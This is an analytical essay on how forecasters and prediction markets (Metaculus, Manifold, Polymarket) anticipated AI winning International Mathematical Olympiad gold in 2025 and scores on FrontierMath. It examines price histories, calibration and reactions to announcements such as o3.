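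## Olympiad gold forecasts up to the eve of the result

Forecasters had more than four years to predict an olympiad gold, compared with six weeks for FrontierMath before o3. Metaculus opened its question in March 2021, and the median forecast moved from the 2040s to 2026 over the next three years. On Manifold, the probability of a gold by the end of 2025 was above 80% at the start of that year. It then fell for months and was about 40% or lower when OpenAI announced a gold-medal score on 19 July.

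### The median date on Metaculus

After the announcement, people shared a list of Metaculus median forecasts for the year of the first AI gold: 2043 as of July 2021, 2029 as of July 2022, 2028 as of July 2023 and 2026 as of July 2024. The list ended with the actual result in July 2025.

The title on the list mentioned only "an AI", but the medians almost certainly come from Metaculus's question about an open-source AI. That question opened on 8 March 2021, early enough to supply all four medians, whereas Metaculus's question on publicly available language models opened in August 2024, after the last of them. The latest figure also fits the open-source question, which had 281 forecasters and a median of July 2026 in October 2024.

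The list therefore compares forecasts of one event with the date of another. Someone who expected an open-source gold in 2026 may well have expected a private company to win gold in 2025. If DeepSeek's open model of November 2025 counts, the October 2024 median was about eight months late, and the result fell well inside the middle half of the distribution, which ran from March 2025 to October 2028. The open-source condition matters much less for the oldest figure, a median of 2043, which was about 18 years late for either event.

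Most of the correction came between July 2021 and July 2022, when the median forecast fell by 14 years. Google announced Minerva's record on the MATH benchmark at the end of that period, which may explain part of the change.

The median forecast for Olympiad gold hardly moved in the last year before the result. It was 7 April 2026 in February 2025, after o3, and 21 June 2026 on 4 July 2025, according to a list of related questions on Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023). Many of the forecasts were probably old, because only three people had joined the question between October and February. The lower quartile in February was 4 February, so forecasters still put about a quarter of their probability on dates that had passed or were about to pass.

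The question on publicly available language models had only 21 forecasters in March 2025, but they were more optimistic. Their median was 1 December 2025, and the middle half ran from 27 June 2025 to 13 September 2026. Linear interpolation gives about a 28% chance by 19 July. Any public model that won gold would also be an AI that won gold, so these forecasters should have given at least that chance to a gold by any AI. By 4 July their median had moved back to 10 January 2026.

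### Manifold's prices

Early on, Manifold's main market, based on the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky, was far above Christiano's forecast of 8% and Yudkowsky's of at least 16%. A commenter under Christiano's post reported betting it down from 58% to 40%. Because one person could move the price by 18 points, neither price is strong evidence of what a crowd believed.

Some sceptics gave higher odds than Christiano. In the comments on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, one put the chance of a gold by 2026 at 30–35%, provided the AI hadn't trained on old contest problems. Others thought this condition ridiculous, since human contestants practise on those problems for years.

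The main market stood at 69% after Google DeepMind's silver-medal score in July 2024, according to a comment on *AI achieves silver medal standard*. It was still near 70% that autumn, when a trader on Manifold offered 10,000 mana to buy at that price. Around the turn of the year, after o3, one trader there called "the jump to 85%" a crazy change of mood from a year before, and another moved the price from 81% to 82%. In February, some Manifold traders placed orders to buy at up to 91%, though they may have bought at lower prices.

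The table compares the main market with the one that covered only the 2025 olympiad.

| Date in 2025 | Main market | 2025-only market |
|---|---|---|
| January | 81–85% | 77% |
| April | 82% | 69% |
| 24–25 May | 69% | 51–52% |
| 7 June | 58% | 45% |
| 1 July | — | 44% |
| 9 July | — | 38% |
| 12 July | 45% | — |
| 18 July | 26% or about 40% | — |

Manifold's 2025-only market stood at 77% with 52 traders on 31 January. An undated copy of the page shows 69% with 142 traders and includes a comment that mentions a test from 2 April. The market was at 51% with 206 traders on 24 May and at 44% with 294 traders on 1 July. Another undated copy shows 52% with 216 traders, and that trader count should place it between those two dates. It is probably from late May, because Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO*, saved on 25 May, lists the same market at 52%.

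That Manifold list also gives the main market's 69%, and a copy saved on 7 June gives 58%. The last two firm Manifold prices before the contest are 38% for the 2025-only market on 9 July, with 318 traders, and 45% for the main market on 12 July, with about 2,900. The April figure for the main market is less certain because it comes from a link preview in a Manifold comment, and the preview may be older than the comment.

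The main market's probability was higher throughout, partly because it allowed an announcement as late as December. In late May, traders gave a 92% chance of gold by 2027, so most of the disagreement was about whether it would come in 2025 or slightly later. In June, they gave only an 11% chance that an AI would take first place in the 2025 contest.

Small markets on the same topic were less reliable. In late May, one gave a 40% chance that the first gold would come in 2026 or 2027, which is incompatible with a 69% chance of one by the end of 2025. Another, with 14 traders, still gave an 8% chance that the first gold had come in 2024, ten months after that year's contest.

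People who discussed the price after the announcement disagreed about what it had been the day before. One, apparently speaking of the main market, said it had fallen from 50% a week earlier to about 26% because nobody had reported an attempt. Another said it had been about 40%. For 18 July, 26% is the better estimate, because the first commenter gave a reason for the drop and a starting point that roughly matches the 45% from 12 July. The 40% could be a price from a few days earlier or a rough reading of the chart, but only the log of trades could confirm the actual price.

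In the spring, one trader put the real-money prices at about 30% and Manifold's at about 70%. The comment dates from between early April and late May, since it appears in the 216-trader copy but not the 142-trader one. These are one person's round figures, and the trader didn't name an exchange. Even 30% may have been too high given what the contracts required. On 4 July, Metaculus forecasters gave a 17% chance that someone would win XTX Markets' main prize in 2025, and the only other resolution source in Polymarket's contract was the dormant Grand Challenge.

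### Why the price fell

In late March, researchers gave leading language models the problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has the same format as the international contest and similar difficulty. The models scored under 5%. One trader on Manifold thought this should greatly change the views of the site's many AI enthusiasts.

At the start of April, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on these poor scores, getting about 25% on the same problems. A sceptic pointed out that the problems had been public for two weeks by then, hinting that the model might have seen them. In May Google reported 49% for Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that spends longer on each problem and was not yet available to the public.

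The best reported score rose from under 5% to almost 50% in about two months, yet the 2025-only market fell from the beginning of April to the end of May. The first result may have started the fall, but the later ones should have reversed it if traders had been betting on language models.

Most traders seem to have been betting on AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's specialised theorem prover. Even the trader who wanted people to update on the March result said that language models had never been the most likely route to gold. On 4 July, Manifold traders put the chance of gold for any model published before the contest at 12%. Only nine people had traded on that market, but its low price suggests that the 38–44% on the 2025-only market was mostly a bet on a system that a company hadn't shown yet.

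Forecasters had decent reasons to doubt AlphaProof too. It had failed both combinatorics problems in 2024 and taken up to three days on others. One trader said it had arguably been lucky that the hardest problem that year was algebra. In autumn 2024, another had listed three ways to miss gold: an unfortunate set of problems, difficulty in cutting the computing to four and a half hours a day, and Google DeepMind deciding that an attempt wasn't worth the cost.

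One trader who bet on No guessed that people proposing problems would try them on a language model first and change them until it failed. Others replied that contestants don't have access to models, so the organisers had no reason to care whether a model could solve the problems. A trader who bought 500 mana of No had watched an interview with Terence Tao, inferred that AI couldn't solve the problems in the time allowed, and suspected Tao of having inside information.

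As the contest approached, the main doubt was whether anyone would attempt it, since no company had announced plans to. Epoch AI was surprised that Google had published no AlphaProof results on the USA olympiad or on the Putnam, the leading American university contest.

The drop in the last week depended heavily on the fact that no company had reported a gold. Traders moved from 45% to 26%, which cut the odds from 0.82 to 0.35, or 43% of their earlier value. If the lack of reports was their only reason, the move was right only if a company with a gold had about a 57% chance of announcing it by 18 July.

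This was much too high, since the exams had ended only on 16 July and, according to Harmonic, a start-up that also entered a system, the olympiad's board had asked participants to hold their results until 28 July. Traders couldn't easily have known about the request, but the 2025-only market allowed results until 20 August, so two days without an announcement should have changed their forecasts very little.

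During those days, MathArena also tested public models on the new problems. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 31%, which wasn't enough for a bronze. This was a good reason to lower the odds of a public model winning gold, but a weaker reason to doubt the companies' unreleased systems.

### Greg Burnham's forecasts

Greg Burnham wrote the most detailed forecast before the contest, in the preview for Epoch AI. Burnham treated specialised provers and general language models separately, and distinguished winning the medal from having the abilities that might produce it.

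Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released its results. Almost all of that probability came from cases where long, mechanical arguments could solve the problems. In 2024 AlphaProof had solved the hardest problem by repeatedly applying the given property until it had covered every case, producing a proof that people would find tedious to read. Burnham gave only a 5% chance that it would impress with its creativity.

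The forecasts for language models were lower. Burnham gave a 60% chance that at least one would solve three problems, enough for a bronze or silver, and a 5% chance that one would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, normally the hardest of each day.

The AlphaProof forecast was much higher than the market's, but the two measured different things. If AlphaProof had been the only possible route to gold, a 38% price and Burnham's 70% would together imply about a 54% chance that Google would release a result, which Burnham didn't estimate. The preview noted that Google might publish only good results, and that the chance of gold given a release was therefore probably higher than 70%.

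### The result

OpenAI announced its score on 19 July and Google DeepMind followed on 21 July. Both systems solved the first five problems but not the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42. The gold threshold was also 35, so either system would have missed gold with one point fewer.

Three former olympiad medallists graded each of OpenAI's proofs and had to agree on the score. OpenAI's model worked for hours in ordinary language, and its proofs were hard to read, full of clipped sentences and self-reassurance. Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Deep Think, which explored several approaches in parallel. The company had given it good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints on olympiad mathematics. The official graders found most of its proofs easy to follow.

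Burnham's 70% can't be scored, because Google didn't release an AlphaProof result. The forecast that a language model would solve at least three problems was right. Taken literally, the 5% forecast was wrong, with 4.3 bits of surprise, because both models solved problem 3. But that problem was much easier than usual. More than 15% of contestants solved it, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years.

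Burnham's review for Epoch AI, published in August, used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team.

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | How the two systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Ground through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it the way people do |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it the way people do |
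| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it the way people do |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Failed |

An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 contest had only one hard problem, and Chen had given just two others since 2000 a difficulty rating that high. He rated the other five problems at 25 or below, which had happened in only one other year since 2000.

Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the USA olympiad in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Burnham concluded that the five solved problems required only abilities that AI had already shown. The sixth was so hard that failing to solve it also revealed little about AI's abilities.

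Problem 1 was the easiest for people, yet no public model solved it in MathArena's tests. It is about lines that cover a triangle of points. A person can see that in any large triangle one line must run along a side, remove that line, and repeat until only a small case is left. The two systems needed paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion, apparently because language models have little spatial intuition.

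Burnham thought the real advance was in reliability, because each system could submit only one proof per problem and none of its five proofs had a gap. If failures were independent, a system with a 90% chance on each of five problems would solve all five only 59% of the time, and one with an 80% chance on each would do so 33% of the time.

### How the verdict depends on the date

The main market's score gets much worse as the result approaches.

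| Date in 2025 | Price | Brier score | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn of the year | 85% | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 12 July | 45% | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| 18 July, lower account | 26% | 0.55 | 1.94 |
| 18 July, higher account | 40% | 0.36 | 1.32 |

The market's forecast looks excellent in the first row, but on 12 July it was slightly worse than a coin flip, and on the eve of the result it was clearly worse than one, whichever account is right. Forecasts normally improve as an event approaches, but this one got worse for half a year while the technology improved.

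The price on the eve of the result is weak evidence of bias on its own, but the full price history is stronger evidence. If a market's prices are accurate probabilities, today's price is the average of its possible later prices. A contract at 85% must either fall to 26% or reach 100% without doing so. Solving 85 = 26q + 100(1 − q) gives q, the chance of such a fall, as about 20%. After a fall to 26%, the event happens 26% of the time, so the chance of falling that far and still ending in a Yes is about 5%. If the low point was 40%, the chance is 10%.

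It is therefore fairly likely that some of the prices were wrong, but the calculation cannot be used to tell which. Traders may have been too confident in January, too pessimistic in July, or both. The calculation also somewhat overstates the evidence for mispricing, because people look back at this market on account of its unusual path.

### Whether traders should have seen it coming

Several commenters argued after the result that the market had put the chance of gold far too low. One said that people treat a score of 30% on a test as if 80% were years away, although a model that can do some of the problems usually needs only more of the same training. Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned five of the seven points on one olympiad problem. The commenter suggested looking for tests on which AI scored above 10% and betting on faster progress than the market expected.

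The same commenter had quickly bought into a market on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI. The market's rules turned out to exclude the big companies' models, because entries had to be open source and run on about $50 of computing. The commenter might therefore have lost the bet even if they were right about AI.

*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* makes a more formal argument. METR, a research organisation, measures AI progress by how long people take to do the tasks a model can complete, and has found that this time has grown exponentially. HCAST is one of its sets of software tasks. Olympiad contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so the post extrapolates the trend to tasks of that length and concludes that a gold by a pure language model was "not unlikely".

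Commenters were not convinced that this showed foresight. One said that someone who had made the forecast would say that it "was predicted". Another doubted that a trend in software tasks could be applied directly to olympiad problems. Including unreleased models, such as the December version of o3, also changes the rate of growth.

Another commenter, also writing after OpenAI's announcement, estimated a score of about 58%, which would earn a bronze close to silver. Gold required 83%. The commenter started from Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the 2025 problems, then added a specialised geometry program and the likely gain from Deep Think. Someone who followed the evidence closely could still have put the chance of gold below 50%.

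The choice of problems also weakens the claim that the price should have been near 100% before the contest. Even a trader who knew exactly how good both systems were would have had to guess how hard the problems would be. With two hard problems instead of one, the systems might well have solved only four. That would have been enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, so the systems would have needed slightly less luck than the rare set of ratings suggests. A price of 38% or 45% in early July still looks somewhat low, but not absurd.

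The price on 18 July is harder to defend. By then the problems were public, and a trader with olympiad experience could see that five of them were manageable. Deep Think had already solved a harder problem. The problem set had turned out largely in AI's favour, yet the price had apparently fallen. The main remaining doubts were whether a company had tried and whether it could write five complete proofs.

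Inside information wouldn't necessarily have helped much earlier. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the result relied on recently developed techniques and surprised many people at the company. About two months before, OpenAI had declined an invitation to a version of the contest with proofs in Lean, and a trader who had heard only about that refusal would have concluded that OpenAI would not take part.

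Few people expected the gold to come from a general language model. Traders on both sides had focused on AlphaProof, and Christiano had thought a traditional theorem prover was most likely to win it. Burnham said on the day of the result that language models' proofs had improved sooner than expected. Shortly before the contest, Christiano wrote on Manifold that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He had thought AI was more likely to solve certain kinds of problems, such as geometry and inequalities, and estimated that solving these would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years.

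The markets paid out for any kind of AI, so a trader who bought at 70% because of AlphaProof won for the wrong reason. The high prices of early 2025 therefore make the crowd look more perceptive about language models than it was. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, had also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. As a student of Steinhardt's in 2021, he forecast that AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

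## How fast prices moved after each announcement

Manifold's main olympiad market, on whether an AI would win gold by the end of 2025, was open for all four big announcements between July 2024 and July 2025, so it allows the fairest comparison of how traders reacted. Finding the exact price an hour, a day or a week after each announcement would require the market's full trade log. The figures below come from labels on its chart and from comments that quoted the price, and several are therefore ranges.

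The last column shows the share of the gap that the price had closed. The silver medal and o3 announcements didn't settle the market, so those rows use a later price as the final value.

| News | Price before | Price after | Final value | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's silver, 25 July 2024 | 19–39% | 69% that evening | 70% (autumn) | 97–98% |
| o3, 20 December 2024 | 70–78% | 7 points higher, probably within days | 85% (turn of the year) | 47–100% |
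| OpenAI's gold, 19 July 2025 | 26–40% | 93%, probably within two days | 100% | 88–91% |
| Google DeepMind's gold, 21 July 2025 | About 93% | Resolved Yes, date unknown | 100% | 100% at settlement |

### The silver medal and the retracted article

Google DeepMind (2024) announced on 25 July that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, its geometry program, had scored 28 points on that year's olympiad, one short of gold. By then, an online article had leaked the silver medal result and its publisher had retracted the article. Manifold's chart shows the price rising 20 points after the article, which a note on the chart calls "possibly wrong, possibly embargo-breaking", and another 30 points after the official announcement.

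The announcement was public by 16:24 UTC, when Timothy Gowers, one of the mathematicians who evaluated the solutions for Google DeepMind, posted about them on X (the time is encoded in the post's ID number). At about 23:30 UTC, someone discussing the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky gave the market price as 69%. The price may have taken minutes or most of the day to move, but it had essentially settled by that evening, since it was still about 70% in the autumn.

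The starting price is less certain. If the two rises add up, the market stood at 19% before the leak. If the price fell back after the retraction, or if the labels count some movement twice, it could have started as high as 39%. One trader later recalled buying at "something like 20%", but didn't say when. The share of the gap closed by that evening is nearly the same for either starting price.

If the market did start at 19%, the leak alone took it to 39%, two fifths of the way to 69%. That would be the right price if traders thought the article had a 40% chance of being true and that the price would return to 19% if it was false. A 40% chance seems reasonable for a retracted article, because publishers retract true stories that break an embargo as well as false ones. Measuring only from the official announcement would miss the move caused by the leak, which was a large part of the reaction.

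Traders acted before they knew exactly what AlphaProof had done. Three of the four solved problems asked contestants to find an answer and then prove it, and a Manifold commenter argued that the system had been given the answers and only had to supply the proofs. Google DeepMind's announcement said that AlphaProof had determined the answers itself. Gowers confirmed this at 14:15 UTC the next day, almost 15 hours after the market was at 69%. The early traders were right, but they could have avoided the risk that the commenter was correct by waiting for this confirmation.

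### The smaller reaction to o3

On the day OpenAI presented o3, Willison (2024) quoted Chollet's view that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." The implications for the olympiad, which requires proofs, were less clear because o3's best results were on puzzles and problems with short answers.

The chart shows a 7-point rise beside a user's question about who would test o3-mini on the 2024 olympiad. OpenAI announced o3-mini together with o3 on 20 December, so the rise probably came that day or soon after. The market had been at about 70% in the autumn and reached 85% around the turn of the year. The 7 points were a little under half of the remaining rise to 85% if the market was still at 70% just before the announcement, and all of it if the market had already reached 78%.

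Some traders on Manifold thought the market had moved too much. One complained that AlphaProof, the original reason for the high price, "hasn't made any noise since July". Another argued that o3 had created a second way for AI to win gold, because a later reasoning model might succeed even if AlphaProof achieved nothing more. The counterargument was that o1 and o3 still had trouble writing rigorous proofs.

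The possibility that a reasoning model would win gold could justify the whole rise, but only if that possibility was quite likely. If AlphaProof alone had a 70% chance of gold, a reasoning model would need an independent 50% chance to bring the total to 85%, since 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. That was a high estimate for models that couldn't yet write good proofs. The sceptics had the better argument on the evidence available, though a reasoning model did win gold seven months later.

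In February, Manifold traders discussed a new paper on AlphaGeometry 2, which had solved 42 of the 50 geometry problems set at olympiads since 2000. The trader who raised it then realised that it described the system behind the silver-medal result from the previous July. The price had already moved after that result, so anyone who bought because of the paper was counting the same progress twice. When someone asked why DeepSeek's efficiency gains weren't raising the price, the reply was "already priced in, probably".

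Manifold's FrontierMath prices from mid-December and February are too far apart to show how quickly traders there reacted to o3.

### Slow medians on Metaculus

Metaculus's forecast of when an open-source model would first win Mathematical Olympiad gold barely moved after o3 was announced. The median date went from July 2026 in October 2024 to 7 April 2026 in February 2025. Interpolating between the quartiles and the medians gives a chance of an open-source gold by the end of 2025 that rose from about 40% to about 44%. Manifold's main market rose by up to 15 points over roughly the same period.

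Part of that difference is justified, because o3 was not open source. But the February forecast was also out of date, with about a quarter of its probability still on dates that had passed or were about to pass. Anyone who had recently thought about the question would have moved that probability to later dates.

Removing past dates from an old forecast can also hide the effect of good news about AI. If a quarter of a forecaster's probability is on past dates, removing it and scaling up the rest moves the median to what used to be the 62.5th percentile. The forecast becomes later even if the forecaster is no more pessimistic. If o3 has also made them more optimistic, the two changes partly cancel out, and the median may hardly move.

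Forecasters may also have stopped updating their predictions on the ARC-AGI question that opened in October 2024. Its median was still August 2025 two months after o3 passed 85%. This is weaker evidence, since some forecasters may have decided that o3's expensive run didn't count.

Some Metaculus forecasts did keep up with the news. The FrontierMath question was only sixteen days old when o3 was announced, and its February median of 65.7% clearly reflected o3. New questions attract forecasters who start from the current news, so they depend less than old questions do on earlier forecasters returning to update their predictions.

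The AI Digest survey avoided this problem because each respondent started from scratch, so its FrontierMath median could jump from about 10% to about 50% after o3. A survey can reflect news on the first day if enough new people answer it.

Metaculus medians move slowly, so they are a poor measure of surprise in the first day or week after an announcement. Market prices are a better measure, but a fast move may reflect only a few traders' opinions, even in the main olympiad market, which had about 2,900 traders by July 2025.

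### OpenAI's self-graded gold

Alexander Wei posted OpenAI's gold score on X at 07:50 UTC on Saturday, 19 July 2025, according to the post's ID number. Willison (2025) linked to the post the same day in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The post went up at 12:50 a.m. in California and 3:50 a.m. in New York, when many American traders were presumably asleep, so slow price movement in the first hour would not be good evidence that they doubted the claim.

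A commenter under Christiano's post wrote that the market had "jumped up to 93%". The comment is undated but probably came before Google DeepMind's announcement on Monday, since the commenter cites only OpenAI's announcement and says the result didn't yet meet the standards of the bet. The two recollections of the price on the eve of OpenAI's announcement, 26% and about 40%, make little difference here, since the market had closed 91% of the gap to 100% in the first case and 88% in the second.

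Most of the price move almost certainly came before any official grading. This made sense because the market's rules let Christiano accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. OpenAI had also published its proofs, so other mathematicians could check them for mistakes.

OpenAI's quick announcement removed another doubt. Earlier in the year, a trader on Manifold had argued that nobody could be more than 80% confident in Yes, because Olympiad solutions appear online almost immediately. Any model released by December would have seen them, the trader reasoned, so the outcome would depend on whether "two random people" considered the test fair. Christiano had promised to give a company the benefit of the doubt if it announced its score within a week of the exams, and OpenAI did so after three days.

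Terence Tao was slower to accept the result, and declined to comment on any self-reported competition score unless the company had disclosed its method in advance. He said a team could do far better if, for example, it had several days per problem, or if its leader submitted only the best of six solutions and quietly withdrew when none was good enough. These were fair objections to comparing AI systems with each other or with students, but they mattered less to the market, which depended on what Christiano or Yudkowsky would accept.

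The last 7 points may reflect doubt about the grading, how OpenAI had run the test, or when the market would resolve. Traders also had little reason to push the price higher, because buying Yes at 93% would return at most 7.5%.

### The official result two days later

Google DeepMind announced its own gold on Monday, 21 July, with grades from the olympiad's official coordinators. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, said it had waited because the olympiad's board wanted independent experts to verify the results first. Willison had heard a rumour that the company was waiting for approval from its publicity staff, but this turned out to be wrong (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

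Google DeepMind's announcement could raise the main market by at most about 7 points. Some traders may also have expected it, since a weekend post on X claimed that the company had reached gold on Friday. The small move therefore doesn't show that traders put little value on official grading. If Google DeepMind had announced first, its result would presumably have caused most of the jump.

The market resolved Yes once Christiano confirmed the result, but the commenter who reported this gave no date. Without a date, there is no way to tell how much of the last 7 points came from the official grades and how much from his confirmation.

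The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, a small market with 16 traders, was apparently willing to accept a company's own score as well as an official result. The mathematics option resolved Yes around 21 July, and the evidence in the comments was Google DeepMind's official result. The informatics option also resolved Yes, and the evidence there was a paper reporting that o3 had reached gold on the 2024 informatics olympiad.

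### Trades made before reading the rules

When OpenAI presented o3, the earliest option in Greenblatt's ARC-AGI market had twelve days left. Zvi's *o3 oh my* quoted a thread that gave o3's scores as 87.5% and 91.5%. Both scores came from the expensive runs, which far exceeded the market's cost limit. One trader on Manifold bought Yes too quickly, then noticed that the efficient run had scored only 83% on the public puzzles and sold the shares for 477 mana.

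Selling at a loss was still better than holding on, because the option eventually paid nothing. About three months after the trader sold, someone was still asking Greenblatt whether the option should resolve No. The share closed is negative when traders move a price away from the eventual outcome, however quickly they react. For example, if a hypothetical contract jumped from 5% to 50% on the news and then resolved No, its share closed would be −900%.

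Traders could make a similar mistake after the olympiad news in July. On Manifold, the market that required a publicly accessible model resolved No on 29 July, ten days after OpenAI's post. Anyone who had bought Yes because of the headline lost, even though both companies' scores were good enough for gold.

Traders in the small market on other olympiads still put AI's chance of gold in physics at 40% after the mathematics result. The market's creator believed the physics exam was entirely written. A trader pointed out that 20 of the exam's 50 points come from laboratory work, so an AI that scored zero there would have almost no chance of gold. Whether 40% was too high depended largely on how the creator decided to treat the laboratory section.

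It was even less clear how the real-money markets would settle, because their olympiad contracts named two mathematics prizes that neither company had won. Suppose a Polymarket trader thought on 18 July that a company had a 40% chance of a gold score, that Polymarket had a 20% chance of counting that score as a Yes, and that someone had a separate 5% chance of winning one of the prizes. A Yes share was then worth about 13 cents. Once the gold scores were certain, it was worth 24 cents. A price that rose only to 24 cents would therefore have fully reflected the news, although it would look like a weak reaction to anyone expecting $1.

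No July prices are available to test this. Kalshi's contract cost 30 cents around April, after $88,019 of trading. On Polymarket, Yes shares ended at a tenth of a cent, so anyone who bought them in July and held them to the end lost nearly all of what they paid.

The price of Polymarket's 2026 contract fell from at least 57 cents to 22 cents or less after AI systems achieved perfect scores. By then there was hardly any doubt about their ability, so the price mostly reflected the chance that the contract would settle as Yes.

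## Whether forecasters overcorrected after o3

Forecasters who have just underestimated a jump in AI may overcorrect, expecting the next jump to be equally big and so forecasting too high. The clearest possible example is FrontierMath, where Metaculus's median forecast in February 2025, two months after o3, was 25 points above the result.

Forecasts can be too high for other reasons. OpenAI had measured o3's 25% itself, using a lot of computing power, so forecasters may have started from an inflated score. AI Digest's rules also excluded some of the highest scores. They didn't allow 16 tries at each problem, which is how an OpenAI system reached 49% on FrontierMath in July 2025.

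### FrontierMath forecasts during 2025

In February, the median Metaculus forecast for the year's best score was 65.7%, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 52% to 78.5%. The median was little changed in March, at 64.7%, according to a sidebar on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022).

AI Digest resolved its question, which Metaculus had copied, at 40.7%. A later copy of the Metaculus version shows 22 forecasters and an estimate of 42.4% but no resolution, so it does not confirm that Metaculus also resolved at 40.7%.

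That result is below the February lower quartile. If forecasters had spread the bottom quarter of their probability evenly from o3's 25% up to 52%, the result would be at about the 15th percentile. Even when forecasts are well calibrated, about one result in seven falls that low, so this miss alone is weak evidence that forecasters overcorrected.

Traders on Manifold also overestimated the score, though by less. Manifold closed the cash version of its market on the same question on 12 February and paid traders at the going prices, which implied a median of about 56%. Traders gave a 38% chance to scores of 65% or more, and 12% to the correct bracket of 40–45%.

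By late October, traders in the play-money version on Manifold had instead shifted toward expecting a low score. They gave a 57% chance to a score under 35%, and the correct bracket had fallen to 9%. They had good reason, because Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) had just reported that no model had scored above 29% in a single run, and only ten weeks of the year remained.

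A separate market, Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?*, had looser rules. It set no limit on cost and allowed systems to run for a week or more.

| Forecast of the best score in 2025 | People | Median or expected score | Chance of less than 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February | 15 | 65.7% | About 14% (interpolated) |
| Manifold, cash version, 12 February | 14 | About 56% | 15% |
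| Manifold, looser rules, mid-2025 | 44 | 55.1% | 27% |
| Manifold, looser rules, late 2025 | 68 | 47.2% | 45% |
| Manifold, play-money version, late October | 113 | Below 35% | 73% |
| Metaculus, later copy | 22 | 42.4% | — |

The expected scores in the market with looser rules are crude because one bracket covered everything from 40% to 74%. In mid-2025, traders gave that bracket a 56% chance. A score of 40.7% falls just inside it, so the traders look well calibrated by that measure, even though their expected score was 14 points too high. One trader on Manifold also asked why this market's price differed so much from that of another market on whether any model would reach 40%, since both seemed to use the same problems.

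On AI Digest's question, the probability of a score below 40% rose from 15% in February to 73% in October, and then the score came in above 40%. If both probabilities were well calibrated, this would happen less than 6% of the time. A 15% probability should rise to 73% in at most about 21% of cases, and the outcome should then go the other way in 27% of those. This is only a rough figure because the two probabilities come from different versions of the market. But Manifold's olympiad probability also moved away from the eventual result, falling for months before the gold medal.

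### Passing 30%, 80%, 85% and 90%

Manifold's question *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved Yes on 31 January 2025, because OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini and the rules accepted a company's blog post. Eight months later, Epoch AI still hadn't seen 30% in a single run. Anyone following the January news would have thought the record had risen seven points in six weeks, and might well have extrapolated from that rise.

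Some traders did expect that kind of pace. Early in the year, they placed orders at 35–40% on Manifold's *Will an AI score over 80% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025*. Copies of the market's page show a price of 31% in March and 20% in April. A smaller Manifold market, *Will any AI model score >80% on Epoch's Frontier Math Benchmark*, required Epoch AI to report or acknowledge the score, and stood at 10% around July.

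The No resolution is weak evidence that 31% was too high. A No had a 69% chance if the true probability of Yes was 31%, and a 95% chance if it was 5%, so the result was only about 1.4 times as likely under the lower figure. The best score was about half of what Yes required, which is stronger evidence.

The early price also conflicted with other prices. According to a note on the Manifold page, traders gave a score over 80% a higher chance than traders in the year-end market gave a score over 65%. If both markets count the same scores, these prices are inconsistent, because any score over 80% is also over 65%. The gap made sense only if traders expected AI Digest to reject a very high score that would count in the other market.

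One buyer of Yes took confidence from the price of a Polymarket contract on a score of 90%, which seemed a much harder target, but both contracts were overpriced. Traders believed about 10% of the problems had errors, so even a perfect system might score only 90%. Another trader replied that betting against the Polymarket contract would be "free money". Struct's *AI model scores 90% on FrontierMath benchmark in 2025*, a record of Polymarket trades, shows 365 traders and $191,000 in volume, with Yes ending at a fraction of a cent.

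The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* had 293 forecasters and resolved No. Users cited the 49% result as a reason to raise the probability, and the likely errors and a ban on tools as reasons to lower it. The resolution doesn't show whether this larger crowd overcorrected, which depends on the probabilities it gave during the year. The February forecasts of the year-end score, made by 15 people, imply about a 17% chance of passing 85% if the top quarter of their probability is spread evenly from 78.5% to 100%.

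A mathematics PhD student who used language models every day commented on Manifold's 80% market that the models had a long way to go. The comment was right about FrontierMath in 2025. After the olympiad, the same student admitted having thought such an achievement was very far away. A sceptic could therefore be right about one test and wrong about the other within months, which is a reason not to treat "too optimistic about AI" as a single trait.

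### What explains the FrontierMath errors

Metaculus's February forecast was too high even if the excluded scores are counted. The 49% score was below the forecast's lower quartile of 52%, and the 57% of problems that models had solved at least once by October was well below its median. The rules matter more for survey respondents who answered after o3. Their median was about 50%, which would have looked almost exact if the 49% had counted.

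The inflated starting score explains more, because Epoch AI, whose testing settled the question, never measured o3 above 18.7%. Part of the gap between that figure and OpenAI's 25.2% may come from the choice of problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290.

The effect of the starting score depends on how people extrapolated from it. If Metaculus forecasters added a fixed gain to o3's score, starting from 18.7% would have lowered their median from 65.7% to about 59%. If they multiplied the score, the median would have been about 49%. The starting score therefore accounts for between a quarter and two thirds of the 25-point error. For the survey's later group, which started from 24%, the same two corrections give 45% and 39%, so the starting score could explain half or all of that group's error.

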